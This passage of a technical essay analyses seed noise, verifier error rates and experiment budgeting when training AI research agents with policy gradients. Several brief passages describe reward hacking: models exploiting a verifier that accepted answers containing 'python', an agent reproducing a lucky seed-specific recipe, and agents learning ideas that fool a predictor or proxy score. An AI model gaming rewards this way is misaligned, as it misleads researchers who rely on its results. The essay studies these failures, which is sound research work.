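More training on the same problem cannot correct a wrong answer key, but training on other problems can still teach the right method. A research agent that works on one problem with one validation set has no other problems to learn from. It can only average fixed errors across related proposals, as in the weight-averaging example.

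### How much of the disagreement this explains

Plesner and colleagues redrew their noise each time and say their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots in a verifier. Zhu and Kang used persistent errors, so both results can be right. Gupta and Joshi resolve the apparent contradiction in the same way.

The distinction between fresh and fixed errors explains when repetition and corrections can help, but it does not predict the size of the loss. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the errors were fixed, making 10% of the keys wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, where the noise was fresh, reversing 10% of individual programs' results lowered the best score by 3.6 points. Fixed errors therefore do not always do more damage, though the experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not show that fresh noise is worse.

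Results also depend on the model and benchmark. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's review, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. A possible reason is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the evidence for robustness to noisy rewards depends heavily on one model family.

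Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When such a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Some programming tests also accepted incorrect programs, but this did not lower accuracy on new problems, because the model did not learn to produce more such programs.

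By this criterion, reusing a seed produces a dangerous kind of error. The agent can find the lucky recipe B by trying it and reproduce its score by proposing it again, without understanding why B does well under seed 42. With fresh seeds, B loses this advantage on the next run.

### How noisy an experiment's reward is by the same measure

To compare seed noise with these results, suppose an experiment earns a reward of 1 if it beats the unmodified recipe's true average score, and 0 otherwise. A useless research choice then passes 50% of the time. The better choice in the running example, with a true effect of 0.5 points and seed noise of 1.5, passes with probability

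Φ(0.5/1.5) = Φ(0.33) ≈ 0.63

The verifier therefore has a false-positive rate of 50% and a false-negative rate of 37%, so J is about 0.13. This is far below the 0.7 in Cai and colleagues' main test and close to the lowest value El Mansouri and colleagues tested, at which accuracy fell by 26 and 31 points.

Lowering J from 0.7 to 0.13 would slow learning by a factor of about 5 under the equation for very large groups, where learning time grows as 1/J. The number of runs needed to tell two choices apart grows faster, roughly as 1/J². With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives (J = 0.7), three runs each of a right and a wrong answer are enough to identify the right one with an error rate of at most 5%. In the running example (J = 0.13), comparing pass rates takes 77 runs of each choice.

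A penalty for drifting from the original model also matters more at low J. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that starts with a 50% success rate and has a penalty weight of 0.2 settles at almost 100% when J is 0.7, but at only 79% when J is 0.13 with the error rates above.

These figures assume that the unmodified recipe's true average is known. If the agent reran that recipe once for every comparison, the extra noise would lower J to 0.09. If it ran the recipe only once and reused the score, any luck in that score would be a fixed error. A score 1.5 points too high would reduce the pass rates to 16% and 25%, again giving a J of 0.09. This error raises the threshold equally for every choice, so it slows learning but does not make the worse choice look better.

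Plesner and colleagues' success at J = 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that a research agent can learn at J = 0.13. Their scores dropped substantially at 40% noise, where J is 0.2. Their milder results also come from reversing whole groups, whereas seed noise affects individual experiments.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A research agent usually receives a continuous score, so in the running example, comparing two choices takes 49 runs of each instead of 77. Fresh seed noise also leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so there is no bias to correct.

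In mathematics, a verifier with random errors accepts all right answers at the same rate, but in research J depends on the size of the effect. A true improvement of 0.1 points passes 53% of the time and one of 3 points passes 98% of the time, so J is 0.03 for the first and 0.48 for the second. J can't exceed 0.5 as long as a useless choice passes half the time. If true effects are spread symmetrically around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, helpful choices pass 60% of the time on average and harmful ones 40%, which gives an average J of 0.20, somewhat higher than for the single pair.

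Rad and colleagues' model also treats all right answers as equally valuable, so within the model it does no harm if GRPO concentrates on whichever right answer was most likely at the start. If GRPO did the same when training a research agent, the agent could keep producing a familiar small improvement and miss a rare large one.

The mathematics and programming studies also used many more samples. Zhu and Kang's noisy dataset had 12,769 problems, and the model wrote 16 answers per problem in each of three passes, or about 613,000 answers. Si and colleagues' nanoGPT agent ran at most 8,704 experiments. Even if noise only slows learning, the number of extra samples needed to compensate can be acceptable in mathematics but exceed a research agent's whole experiment budget.

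Some research choices also barely differ in value. In the running example, about 16% of proposals have a true effect within 0.1 points of the average. If that average is zero, whether they pass is almost a coin toss, but choosing the wrong one of two such proposals loses at most 0.2 points per experiment. An answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so we can't directly use accuracy under a noisy verifier to calculate how much improvement a research agent would lose.

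## How to spend a fixed number of experiments

A research agent with a fixed budget can try many ideas once each, or fewer ideas several times each. One run per idea is usually best for training the agent, as long as producing an idea takes little compute compared with running an experiment. To find one recipe to keep, the agent should rerun its leading candidates many times.

### Repeats or new ideas for a policy gradient

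Suppose producing an idea, including its code, costs c, and running it once costs e. The agent runs each idea k times with fresh seeds and uses the average score as the reward. Averaging reduces the variance from seed noise to σ²/k but leaves the variance from true effects at τ². A budget B pays for B/(c + ke) ideas, and the variance of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the number of ideas. With the same approximation that gave the slowdown factor 1/ρ,

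Var(ĝ) ∝ (τ² + σ²/k)(c + ke) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives

τ²c + σ²e + kτ²e + σ²c/k

Extra repeats increase kτ²e, because they leave less of the budget for new ideas. They decrease σ²c/k, because the agent learns more from each idea it has already paid for. The sum is smallest when these two terms are equal:

k = (σ/τ) · √(c/e)

In the running example, the formula becomes k = 3 · √(c/e). One nanoGPT experiment in Si and colleagues' system takes up to 200 GPU-minutes. If producing an idea took 2 GPU-minutes, k would be 0.3, so the agent should run each idea once, which is the minimum. Two runs per idea are better than one only when producing an idea takes more than about 22% as much GPU time as a run.

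Repeating experiments is worthwhile when they are fast. Some of the Kaggle programs finished in less than a second, so writing one could easily take as long as running it ten times. The best number of runs per program, k, is then 9 or 10, and an agent that ran each program once would need 2.9 times the budget to get an equally precise gradient.

If generating ideas takes no resources, running each idea k times instead of once multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the reliability of a single run. In the running example, ρ is 0.1, so each extra repeat adds 10% of the single-run variance, and running every idea twice would be a small mistake. If ρ were 0.8, each extra repeat would add 80%.

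### Choosing one idea to keep

The table shows how 1,000 runs serve each purpose in the running example if generating ideas takes no resources. The last column is the average true effect of the idea with the highest average score, in points above the average proposal.

| Runs per idea | Ideas | Gradient variance relative to single runs | True effect of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
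| 2 | 500 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.9 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.86 |

The advice differs because a policy gradient adds up results from the whole batch, so good and bad luck largely cancel across 1,000 different ideas. An agent that keeps the top-scoring idea relies on that idea's own score, so the other 999 scores don't cancel its luck.

An equal split is still wasteful, because it spends as many runs on weak ideas as on strong ones. Sequential halving, a standard method for best-arm identification, drops the worse half of the candidates after each round and divides the next round's runs among the rest. With 128 ideas, the agent runs each once and keeps the best 64. It runs those twice each and keeps 32, then runs those four times each, and so on until it compares the last two with 64 runs each. Each of the seven rounds uses 128 runs,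 for a total of 896.

By a rough calculation, the idea chosen by sequential halving has a true effect of about 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.93 for the best equal split and 1.3 for the best of the 128 ideas. Sequential halving drops an idea that good in the first round about one time in five, but the runs it saves by discarding half the ideas early more than make up for this.

The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* follows a simpler version of the same plan. It first measures seed noise by running a baseline configuration with ten seeds. During the search, it runs each configuration once, and its software rejects repeats. It then reruns the top few candidates on fresh seeds and counts a candidate as an improvement only if its new average beats the baseline by at least 2σ.

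The reruns changed the winner on both of the paper's problems. In a spacecraft-docking task where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33, but that configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. Another candidate averaged 0.38 and replaced it, beating the baseline by 5.2σ. On the other problem, a rendezvous between two spacecraft, the new winner beat its baseline by 15σ.

A 2σ threshold suits effects of that size but would be far too strict in the running example. It would require a gain of 3 points, which is six times the effect spread, so almost no single idea could pass, no matter how many times the agent reran it. A threshold set in standard errors works better for small effects because the standard error shrinks with more runs.

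The noise can also differ between configurations. On the rendezvous problem, the standard deviation was 0.26 meters for the baseline and 0.007 meters for the final policy. A difference of 0.09 meters between two good policies would be about a third of the baseline's standard deviation but about 13 times the final policy's.

### Where the case for single runs fails

The derivation minimizes the variance of one gradient estimate, and three common features of research-agent training can make that the wrong target.

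GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Repeating runs reduces this standard deviation. In the running example, nine runs per idea lower it from 1.58 to 0.71 points, which makes the average update 2.2 times as large. If the step size and the penalty for drifting from the original model stay fixed, repeats may therefore appear to help more than they do. Researchers could get much the same effect without extra runs by raising the step size and weakening the penalty.

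Rewards based on a maximum are a more serious exception. If training reinforces only the top scorer of each batch, every update picks one winner, so repeats help as they do in the last column of the table. The agent must average those repeats, because rewarding the best of three runs would add 0.85σ to each idea's reward on average, which is 1.3 points in the running example and more for a noisier idea.

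A gradient estimate is valuable because many updates can build on one another, but 1,000 nanoGPT experiments allow only about eight updates. If the policy barely changes over those updates, the most valuable result of training may be the best idea in the log, and identifying it requires rerunning the leading candidates.

### Running different ideas with the same seed

If ideas A and B run with the same seed, they may share some of their luck. Writing ρₛ for the correlation between their scores across seeds, the variance of the difference is

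2σ²(1 − ρₛ)

When A and B share seeds and ρₛ = 0.5, telling them apart takes 25 runs of each instead of 49. In policy-gradient training, a whole batch can share a seed, and subtracting the baseline then removes the noise common to all the ideas. This raises reliability from 0.10 to 0.18 without extra compute. The seed has to change between batches, or the same noise would bias every batch in the same way.

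In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) measured ρₛ in an economic simulation where a learned government policy sets taxes for 100 households. He trained the policy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and most were above 0.9. At 0.9, pairing gives the same precision with a tenth as many runs. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the policy settles into, and that the basic income changes only the details.

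Neural networks that share a seed often lose this connection during training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares two runs with the same seed, one of which had a single weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test examples, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the change caused much less disagreement than a new seed.

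*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing a single bit of one weight produced roughly as much variation as any other source of randomness. Most research choices change a network far more than that. This suggests that ρₛ will often be low after long training, although the experiments don't measure it directly.

How much seed noise two runs share also depends on when the change being tested takes effect. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that tiny disturbances early in training reliably make runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades quickly. A new optimizer acts from the first step, so its runs probably share little seed noise with the baseline runs. A change to the last part of the learning-rate schedule may leave most of the noise shared. Evaluating a running average of the weights doesn't change training,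 so one run can supply the scores with and without averaging.

Measurements from language models are limited to a few seeds:

- *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) compared two versions of a model at two sizes. Pairing by seed cut the standard deviation of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 30%, which corresponds to a ρₛ of about 0.5. Even so, three seeds were too few to detect an overall difference between the versions.
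- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models under each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Sharing one of the two sources therefore removed 14% to 23% of the variance, though five runs can't establish differences this small.
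- In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three seeds, even with the seeds paired.

Giving two programs the same random seed may not pair their runs at all. If A's network needs more random starting weights than B's, every later random draw shifts. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random-number generators for the agent and its environment. Bouthillier and colleagues give similar advice in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and note that starting weights cannot be paired when the architectures differ.

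Sharing one seed across a batch also has a drawback once the policy proposes only a few basic ideas, as Si and colleagues' nanoGPT agent eventually did. If each run had its own seed, runs of the same idea would act as repeats and average out the noise. A shared seed would affect near-identical programs in nearly the same way, so their noise would not average out, and such a batch needs several seeds.

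### A less noisy score

Averaging m evaluations divides the evaluation part of the noise variance by m and leaves the training part untouched.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used this kind of averaging to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent. In each attempt, Faraday had an hour to reproduce a figure from a published paper without seeing the figure. An AI judge then spent up to ten minutes inspecting the code and results, using a rubric written for that task. Falck and colleagues averaged three such judgments per attempt and report that this helped keep training stable.

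Here the formula for k favors repeated judgments, because an attempt takes six times as long as a judgment. Counting only time, three judgments per attempt are best if the judge's noise is about 1.2 times the spread of all other differences between attempts. But if a lucky seed made the experiment succeed, the judge sees the same lucky result all three times. It can rerun the code and may notice that the result is fragile, but averaging its scores does not average out the seed noise, because the agent's hour of work is not repeated.

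A repeat reduces noise only from the training stages it reruns. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable models from 25 data recipes were to prompts that bypass their safety training. Both pre-training and post-training added random variation. One base model with four post-training seeds gave a standard error of 2.93 points, while two base models with one seed each gave 2.43. By the paper's formula, 12 base models with one seed each are enough for a standard error of 1 point. With fewer than eight base models, no number of post-training seeds would be enough.

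Changing the score can reduce noise more than averaging does. In Falck and colleagues' test, a judge with a general prompt needed eight samples to get its noise as low as the rubric judge's with three. The rubric judge still agreed only weakly with experts. Its rank correlation with human judgments, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the general judge and 0.30 between two humans. Falck and colleagues picked these tasks because the two judges disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

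Suppose an agent chooses ideas by a substitute score whose true effects have a correlation q with the effects that researchers care about. If the substitute has reliability ρ′, it is the better guide when

q · √ρ′ > √ρ

In the running example, √ρ is 0.32, so a substitute with a reliability of 0.5 needs a correlation of only 0.45 to be more useful than a single run of the real benchmark. This threshold applies when choosing among a given set of ideas. Over a long training run, the agent may find ideas that improve only the substitute, which would lower the correlation.

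### Predicting results from past runs

An agent can also reward an idea with a prediction based on all earlier experiments. If the predictor fits d weights to n past runs, its average squared error is about

dσ²/n + bias²

For the recipe with ten optional changes, which has 11 weights, 1,000 past runs reduce the first term to 0.025, which is as precise as averaging 91 reruns of the same idea. But if the predictor ignores interactions between changes and this causes a typical error of 0.3 points, the total is 0.115, equivalent to only 20 reruns. The policy may also learn to propose ideas that the predictor overestimates.

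The agent can remove the bias by running only a fraction p of its ideas, chosen at random, and adding (R − prediction)/p to the predicted reward of each idea it runs. The average reward is then correct however bad the predictor is, provided the predictor was fitted to earlier data. Even if the predictor is perfect and generating ideas takes no compute, the gradient variance for a given number of runs is proportional to σ² + pτ², compared with σ² + τ² without the predictor. In the running example, this saves at most 10% of the runs. A predictor can save much more only if researchers accept some bias.

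### Larger groups

The gradient signal-to-noise ratio S grows in proportion to the number of experiments in an update, but with a fixed total, larger updates mean fewer updates. For a policy that picks uniformly among 101 unrelated choices, one update from 1,000 experiments has an S of 1 and achieves half the gain of a noise-free update. Splitting those experiments into eight updates of 125 gives each update an S of 0.125 and 11% of the noise-free gain, or 89% in total if the gradient changes little between updates. The smaller updates guarantee more progress, provided that researchers also reduce the step size.

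When a batch covers several research problems, the runs need not be spread evenly. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, showed that the total variance is smallest when each problem gets samples in proportion to the square root of its own variance v:

n ∝ √v

In one study, researchers trained models on mathematics problems with an average of four attempts per problem, shifting attempts toward problems with less predictable results. The chance of solving a benchmark problem within eight tries was 9% to 11% higher than with ordinary GRPO. They reported each run at its best checkpoint, which may inflate the figures somewhat.

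With seed noise, v is τ² + σ². Suppose two research problems both have an effect spread τ of 0.5 points, but one has seed noise σ of 0.5 points and the other 3. The square-root rule gives the noisier problem 81% of the runs. This is correct if both problems must count equally in the update, but if the aim is to train an agent on whichever problem it can learn most from, the less noisy one gives far more information per run.

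### Choosing tasks with larger effects

Raising the effect spread from 0.5 to 1.5 points would raise reliability from 0.10 to 0.50, which would help as much as running five times as many experiments for each update. Some research choices have effects this large relative to seed noise. *ReScraper* (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus with five seeds each. The difference in average score was more than three times the seed noise, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026) reported perplexity differences of 0.40 to 1.05, with a standard deviation of at most 0.08 across four seeds.

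Published comparisons tend to report the changes that worked, so they overstate what a typical proposal achieves. An agent trained only on tasks with large effects may learn little about the small improvements still possible in a well-tuned recipe.

Finding high-signal tasks automatically is difficult. The variance filter of Wang and colleagues works in their box-pushing puzzle, but the rewards there contain no noise. Training on only the highest-variance quarter of the puzzles gave a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the lowest-variance quarter.

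On FrozenLake, a grid game in which the player can slip at random, the filter had a clear advantage when randomness was at or below 50%, but none at 80% to 100%. In one GRPO setting on the same game, filtering lowered the success rate by 5 points. The observed variance combines true effects and noise, so noise alone can make a task look informative.

As a quick check before filtering, Wang and colleagues propose dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' reward variances by their mean. The ratio was 0.33 in the setting where filtering hurt and above 1.1 in two settings where it helped. Seed noise can distort this check too. If no idea had any effect on any task, but half of the tasks had seed noise of 0.5 points and half had 3, the ratio would be 0.95 and the filter would select the noisiest tasks.

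The agent can separate the two kinds of variance by running each idea twice with independent seeds, because the covariance between the first and second scores estimates τ² alone. At a reliability of 0.10, however, the agent needs about 400 ideas, or 800 runs, for the estimate to be twice its standard error. Screening tasks this way is practical only when reliability is already fairly high or the agent will use the same tasks for a long time.

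### Two plans for 1,000 runs

Suppose ideas cost almost nothing and the budget is 1,000 runs with the running example's noise.

A good way to train the agent is to divide the runs into eight batches of 125 ideas and run each idea once. The first seven batches are for updates with a small step size. The eighth tests the finished policy, and the first can serve as the comparison because the original policy produced it. The difference between their average scores has a standard error of 0.20 points. An agent that had learned to avoid the worse half of its original choices would improve by 0.40 points, which this test would often detect. Within each of batches two to seven, the ideas can share one seed, or a few seeds once proposals become similar. In the first and last batches, every idea should have its own seed, because luck shared by a whole batch would look like a change in the policy.

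A search for one recipe should use sequential halving on 128 ideas, which takes 896 runs, and spend the remaining 104 runs on fresh seeds, 52 for the winner and 52 for the unmodified recipe. If the average proposal is as good as the unmodified recipe, the expected gain is about 1.1 points, and the final comparison measures it with a standard error of 0.29. That comparison should exclude scores from the halving rounds, because the winner survived those rounds partly by luck.
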